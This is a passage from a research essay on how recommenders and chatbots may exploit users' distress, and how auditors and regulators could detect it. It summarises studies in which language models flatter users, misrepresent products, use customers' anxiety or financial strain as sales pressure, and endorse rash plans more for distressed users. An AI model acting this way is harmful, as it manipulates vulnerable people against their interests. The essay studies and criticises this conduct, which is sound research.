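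The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated chatbot users were much more sycophantic than human ones and became more so as conversations went on. Models trained on simulated ratings may therefore learn habits that real users would not reward. The increase over a conversation matters less for the therapy setting, where the model replied only once. The study's result also requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful encouragement, which seems plausible.

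Companies have begun training on feedback from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, the heart emojis users can attach to a reply. In live tests, the most strongly trained version received 28% more Love reactions. The training reduced scores for helpfulness and safety, and too much of it produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" These averages do not show whether the model treated distressed users differently.

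El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. After training, one of them, Llama, won about 56% of contests against its untrained version, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose slightly, from 2.28% to 2.60%. In a separate test, real people also chose the trained model's descriptions 56% of the time. Because all the customers saw the same pitches, the experiment could not have revealed targeting of vulnerable individuals.

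More recently, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested responses to mood directly in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, though they gave the models a goal instead of having them learn one from feedback. They told 15 models to steer customers towards an option that each model would not otherwise have recommended. The customers' messages were the same except that some said they felt very anxious and could not think straight, while others said they felt calm. The researchers measured how often replies used the stated feeling as a reason or as pressure to take the option, then compared how much the sales goal raised that rate for anxious and calm customers.

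Across nine open-source models, the increase was 6.7 percentage points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. The corresponding difference for customers who were short of money was 10.4 points. For the newest Gemini model in the study, the differences were 19.4 and 21.6 points. Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or financial strain. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever pushed the sales goal, so this behaviour is avoidable. Each model replied only once, to a feeling the customer had already described, so an objective that only ignored changes in mood would have made little difference. Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether real customers would have followed the advice.

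### Combining the objective with a constraint on decisions

A company can add a path-specific constraint to a system's decisions to stop it from profiting from existing distress. The credit model would predict what each user would do if calm, so it would show the offer only to users with a bill due. The table applies both measures to the example with the upsetting post.

| | Gain from the upsetting post, per 1,000 sessions | Distressed users who see the credit offer | Calm users who see it |
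|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | $114 | 90% | 60% |
| Path-specific objective | $0 | 90% | 60% |
| Constraint on decisions | $80 | 50% | 50% |
| Both | $0 | 50% | 50% |

With the constraint alone, a system rewarded for actual sales would still gain $80 by upsetting users, because those with a bill due still accept more often when they are distressed.

A company could train its credit-offer system with a single objective that values every offer as if the user had been calm throughout. Neither causing distress nor finding it would then increase the reward. In the ice-cream experiment, the equivalent agent would always act as if the person were blocking the short way, even when the person was already in the river. Farquhar and colleagues point out that such an inflexible agent scores lower by their measure, but the company wants this inflexibility for credit offers.

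The playlist needs the more flexible version. Distressed users play it more often than calm ones, so a system rewarded for plays also gains by making people sad. If the company valued the playlist as though everyone were calm, it would stop offering quiet music to the people who most wanted it. A path-specific objective that uses the mood each user would have had without the system's influence keeps those recommendations and removes the reward for causing sadness.

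Other researchers have worked on parts of this combination. Everitt and colleagues cite a method by Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser that chooses a policy under path-specific constraints and assumes that the system remembers all past events, but they leave a criterion for path-specific response incentives to future work. The choice of objective is also contentious. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compared eight possible objectives for systems that can influence people's preferences and emotions, and concluded that each may permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. Combining the two measures would not entirely avoid this problem, because a recommender can still make someone sad as a side effect of showing them what they want to see.

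## Testing a system for mood-dependence

Even if a company chooses a suitable objective and constraint for its credit model, its offers can still depend on users' moods, for example because a new feature brings back a proxy that engineers had removed. An auditor can check whether a newly trained attacker can predict mood from the model's representation, whether distressed and calm users see the offer equally often, and whether equal shares of distressed and calm sessions end in a purchase the user later regrets.

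### Three tests that can disagree

A system can pass any one of these tests and fail another. The table shows four systems from the running example, in the version where the platform logs only the hour. We assume that half of the distressed users who accept credit later regret it, compared with a quarter of the calm ones, and that nobody regrets the playlist.

| System | Representation reveals mood | Exposure differs by mood | Regret differs by mood |
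|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model with mood set to calm, sharing a representation with the playlist | yes | no | no |
| Credit model without the hour, ad slots cheaper at night | no | yes | yes |
| Credit offer to everybody | no | no | yes |
| Playlist late at night | yes | yes | no |

When mood is set to calm, nobody receives the credit offer. An attacker can still find the hour in the representation because the playlist model depends on it, so a company could pass the attacker's test only by giving up the playlist.

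The credit model without the hour predicts 6.4% acceptance for everyone, so each showing of the offer is worth 64 cents. If other advertisers would pay 70 cents for the slot by day and 60 cents at night, the offer wins the slot only at night, when it reaches 80% of distressed users and 20% of calm ones. Who sees the offer therefore still depends on mood, even though the representation contains no information about it, because the price of the slot varies with the hour.

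If everybody sees the credit offer, then in every 1,000 sessions, 36 distressed users accept it and 18 of them regret it (6% of distressed sessions), while 28 calm users accept it and 7 of them regret it (1% of calm sessions).

### A panel that reports its mood

The most direct way to test whether exposure depends on mood is to recruit people who agree to report their mood several times a day and share what the platform showed them. *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood* examines a phone questionnaire of this type, with 11 statements such as "I feel lonely" and "I feel relaxed".

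Yap, Skeggs and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents*, tested whether teenagers would take part in such a study. They recruited 358 people aged 13 to 18, sent them three short surveys a day for two weeks, and asked them to donate their Instagram and TikTok records, which UK and EU law entitles users to request. Participants answered an average of 74% of the surveys; 78.9% donated Instagram data and 65.8% donated TikTok data. The study did not test whether content followed mood.

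Donated records may omit some of the ads a user saw, because they contain only what the platform exports. The study in *Real-Time Exposure to Alcohol Content in Digital Media in Adolescents* instead asked 302 teenagers to send a screenshot, photo or description when they came across alcohol in the media, during three 21-day periods. A panel could report credit offers in the same way. But if people are less likely to report an offer when they are distressed, the results will understate how many offers they receive at those times.

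Regret has to be measured in a later survey. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, a 100-day study that questioned adolescents every evening, found negative effects of social media more often than studies that had asked about the past hour. This may be because the harm becomes apparent only on reflection, or because people looking back on a day best remember its most intense or most recent moments. Ifländer and colleagues argue that reports made at the time cannot establish emotional harm on their own, because people do not always recognise the harm. An auditor would therefore need mood reports from the moment of the offer and regret reports from weeks afterwards.

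### Paired accounts and paired conversations

Synthetic accounts let an auditor test a platform without measuring anyone's mood. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, define what such a test estimates:

Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Here π is a fixed way of behaving, s₀ and s₁ are two values of a signal the platform can see, such as the user's age, and Y is an outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in the feed. The audit used 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024, with a language model playing 14 personas, and recorded over 200,000 post impressions. Averaged over all personas, changing the age, gender or location had little effect. But about twice as many individual personas showed significant effects as expected by chance, and the effects differed in direction. An auditor who checked only the average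 could miss a platform that sends more credit offers to distressed tenants and fewer to distressed homeowners.

This design holds behaviour fixed, but mood reaches the platform through behaviour. The auditor therefore has to vary one behaviour, such as the hour of browsing, and keep the rest the same. This only imitates a change of mood, as swapping adjectives in product reviews does. Any difference in the feed is a response to that behaviour, and only data from real people can establish whether the behaviour is a sign of distress.

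*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) tested TikTok with 30 new accounts for a week in January 2026. Half of the accounts first searched for expressions of distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half for help, such as "depression help". The accounts then lingered on mental-health videos, skipped them, or watched every video briefly. TikTok recommended 8,727 videos in total. Mental-health content made up about 45% of recommendations to accounts that lingered on it, 11–13% for those that skipped it, and 16–20% for those that watched everything briefly. The wording of the search had little effect on these shares, but accounts that lingered saw more supportive than harmful videos if they had searched for help, and the reverse if they had expressed distress.

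With only five accounts per condition, the smaller differences are uncertain. The experiment also had no comparison topic, so TikTok may respond the same way to someone who lingers on cookery videos. That response would still matter to a depressed user, even if the system treats distress like any other interest.

*AutoLike* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find the actions that most efficiently steer a feed towards a chosen topic and sentiment, such as sad videos about mental health. This can reveal what a recommender is capable of showing, but not how often ordinary users see it.

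Chatbots are easier to test because the auditor can write the user's whole side of the conversation. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models with simulated users who asked for approval of a rash plan, such as quitting a job to write full time with 500 followers. Each plan came in three versions: all the facts in one message, the same facts spread over several messages, and those messages with expressions of burnout, loneliness or desperation added. They included the second version to check whether a longer conversation alone makes a model more agreeable.

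Another model scored how strongly the replies in 324 conversations endorsed the plan, from 0 to 100. The average was 12.2 for the single message, 18.6 for several neutral messages and 31.5 for the distressed ones. Five models endorsed the plan more when the user was distressed, by between 10 and 23 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change. Each model had only 18 conversations per version, so the differences between models are less certain than the overall effect. Technical faults that cut off or emptied replies had at first made two of the most expensive models seem unaffected.

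### Withholding an offer at random

Researchers can test whether an offer causes regret by withholding it from a random group. Data from panels and paired accounts are not enough, because people who see the offer may differ from those who don't. *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (Rockloff, Browne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which some regular Australian bettors were randomly assigned to opt out of emails, texts and notifications from betting companies. Over two weeks, the 96 people who opted out placed 23% fewer bets than the 131 who did not, spent 39% less and reported 67% fewer short-term harms, such as feeling distressed about their betting.

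These figures probably overstate the effect. The researchers excluded 151 people assigned to opt out who never sent proof that they had done so. Those who completed the paperwork for every betting account may already have been more determined to cut down. The researchers also had no pre-registered analysis plan and call their results exploratory. A platform could avoid the main problem by withholding the offer directly, since participants wouldn't have to do anything to stay in the trial.

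To find out whether the offer harms distressed users more than others, the auditor would also need to know users' moods. Detecting a difference between the offer's effects in two moods takes about four times as many sessions as detecting a single effect of the same size, because there are four groups instead of two and each must be twice as large.

### How many sessions an audit needs

Suppose a system shows an offer in 55% of distressed sessions and 50% of calm ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, an auditor needs about

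n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / gap² = 3.92 / gap²

sessions in each group. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, 1.96 corresponds to the risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to the chance of detection. For a gap of 0.05, n is about 1,570.

Wrong mood labels make the gap look smaller. If labels are right 70% of the time and the two moods are equally common, the sessions labelled "distressed" are 70% distressed and 30% calm. The offer appears in 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 50% = 53.5% of them, and in 51.5% of the sessions labelled "calm". The measured gap is 2 points instead of 5, and the auditor needs about 9,800 sessions per group to detect it. If only 30% of sessions are distressed, as in the running example, the measured gap shrinks to 1.7 points and the auditor needs about 13,200 sessions per group.

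A test that finds no gap is only weak evidence that none exists. With 1,570 sessions per group and perfect mood labels, an auditor who measures identical exposure rates in both groups can rule out only gaps larger than about 3.5 percentage points. If the labels are right 70% of the time and the two moods are equally common, the true gap could be almost 9 points.

The formula treats sessions as independent, but sessions from the same person tend to be alike. In the study by Rockloff and colleagues, lasting differences between people accounted for 42% of the variation in the number of bets and 64% of the variation in harms. If the 42% figure also applied to exposure, a trial that compared different people and collected seven reports from each person would need 3.5 times as many reports as the formula gives, or about 5,500 reports from about 790 people in each group.

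If the auditor instead compares each person's distressed sessions with their own calm ones, lasting differences between people cancel out. About 910 sessions in each mood are then enough, provided everyone contributes equally to both and the gap is the same for everyone. At the response rate Yap and colleagues achieved, 358 people would supply about 11,000 mood reports in two weeks. That panel could detect a 5-point gap if its reports were accurate, but probably not if three in ten were wrong.

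### Measuring mood to prove indifference to it

To show that its decisions don't depend on mood, a company needs to know how some of its users feel, which it may have promised not to track or infer. EU law does not prohibit this outright. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of special categories of personal data, such as health data, unless an exception applies. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga (2023) point out in *EU law and emotion data* that emotions are not on the list. Heart rate and skin conductance count as health data, so an auditor who measured them with wristbands would need an exception, such as explicit consent. An auditor who inferred sadness from a face or a typed message would not need an exception, but would still need a legal basis, as with any personal data. A label such as "depressed" is closer to health data than "sad" is.

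The same gap helps companies that target people by mood. If sadness inferred from clicks is not sensitive data, the proposed Digital Fairness Act's ban on advertising based on sensitive data would not cover ads that use it.

The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition apply only to systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the Act prohibits inferring emotions from such data at work and in education, except for medical and safety reasons, and treats other emotion recognition systems as high-risk. The rules therefore don't cover inferring mood from the hour of a session. The EU's data protection bodies called emotion inference "highly undesirable" and wanted a much wider ban, though with exceptions for health and research.

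Recent amendments to the AI Act may help auditors who need health data. They took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, and extend the legal basis for processing sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the conditions: the processing must be strictly necessary, synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate, and the company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. It is unclear whether favouring distressed customers counts as bias under this rule.

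A small consenting panel avoids much of the difficulty. An outside researcher could collect the mood reports, match them to the offers each member saw, and give the company only the size of the gap. A few hundred people would reveal their moods instead of millions, and they would describe their own feelings, so no classifier could mislabel them. But volunteers may differ from other users, and distressed members may skip more surveys. Ifländer and colleagues warn that people may begin to police their emotions when those emotions are observed, and frequent questions could have the same effect on panel members.

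### Using the mood signal to protect people

Others would keep the mood signal and use it to withhold risky offers or to support users' wellbeing. In the version of the running example with bills, setting mood to calm limited the credit offer to users with a bill due, and 22.5 distressed users per 1,000 sessions still accepted it. If the platform also withheld the offer late at night, the offer would reach 10% of distressed users and 40% of calm ones, and distressed acceptances would fall to 4.5 per 1,000 sessions. At the regret rates assumed earlier, the share of distressed sessions that end in regret would fall from 3.8% to 0.8%, about the same as for calm sessions.

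This system protects distressed users better than one that ignores mood, but it would fail an audit of its representation or its exposure because it deliberately treats them differently. However, the rule withholds the offer from 120 distressed users with a bill due, about 8 of whom would have accepted even if calm, and from 70 calm users. Some of these users may have had a good reason to borrow that night.

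Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, built a system that tries to improve users' moods. An ordinary recommendation model chooses the videos a user is most likely to watch. After three or more days of negative or neutral mood, a reinforcement learning agent takes over. Its reward combines engagement, a bonus when the user's mood improves, and another for improvements in behaviour that appears to influence mood. Compared with the ordinary model alone, the system reduced the average number of days in a negative mood from 5.22 to 2.14 out of 30, while its engagement reward fell by 2.25%.

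The evidence for this is weak. All 1,000 users were simulated, and the researchers inferred their moods from engagement. High interaction with steady viewing counted as "happy", and a lot of scrolling with little watching counted as "stressed". A system that gets people to watch more would therefore appear to improve their moods. Removing the reward for better moods also made little difference. Negative days rose from 14.98 to 15.45, while recovery time fell from 7.82 days to 7.74. The 14.98 negative days for the full system do not match the 2.14 in the main results, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

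The reward also creates an incentive to control the user's mood. It includes a bonus for recovery but no matching penalty for decline, so a user who becomes sad and recovers twice can generate more reward than one who stays content. In the simulation, moods swung less than under the ordinary model, but the problem could still occur with real people.

A company that keeps a mood signal to protect users could later use it to sell to them. One way to reduce this risk is to let users supply the signal themselves. Hasan and Bunescu describe a feature of the music service Deezer that lets listeners choose a mood. This approach suits music recommendation better than lending, because a borrower in distress may not want to say so.

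Evaluators also have to compare protective systems with measures that need no mood data. A lender could make every borrower wait an hour, and a betting company could send promotions only to customers who ask for them. In the study by Rockloff and colleagues, bettors who opted out of promotions reported less harm.
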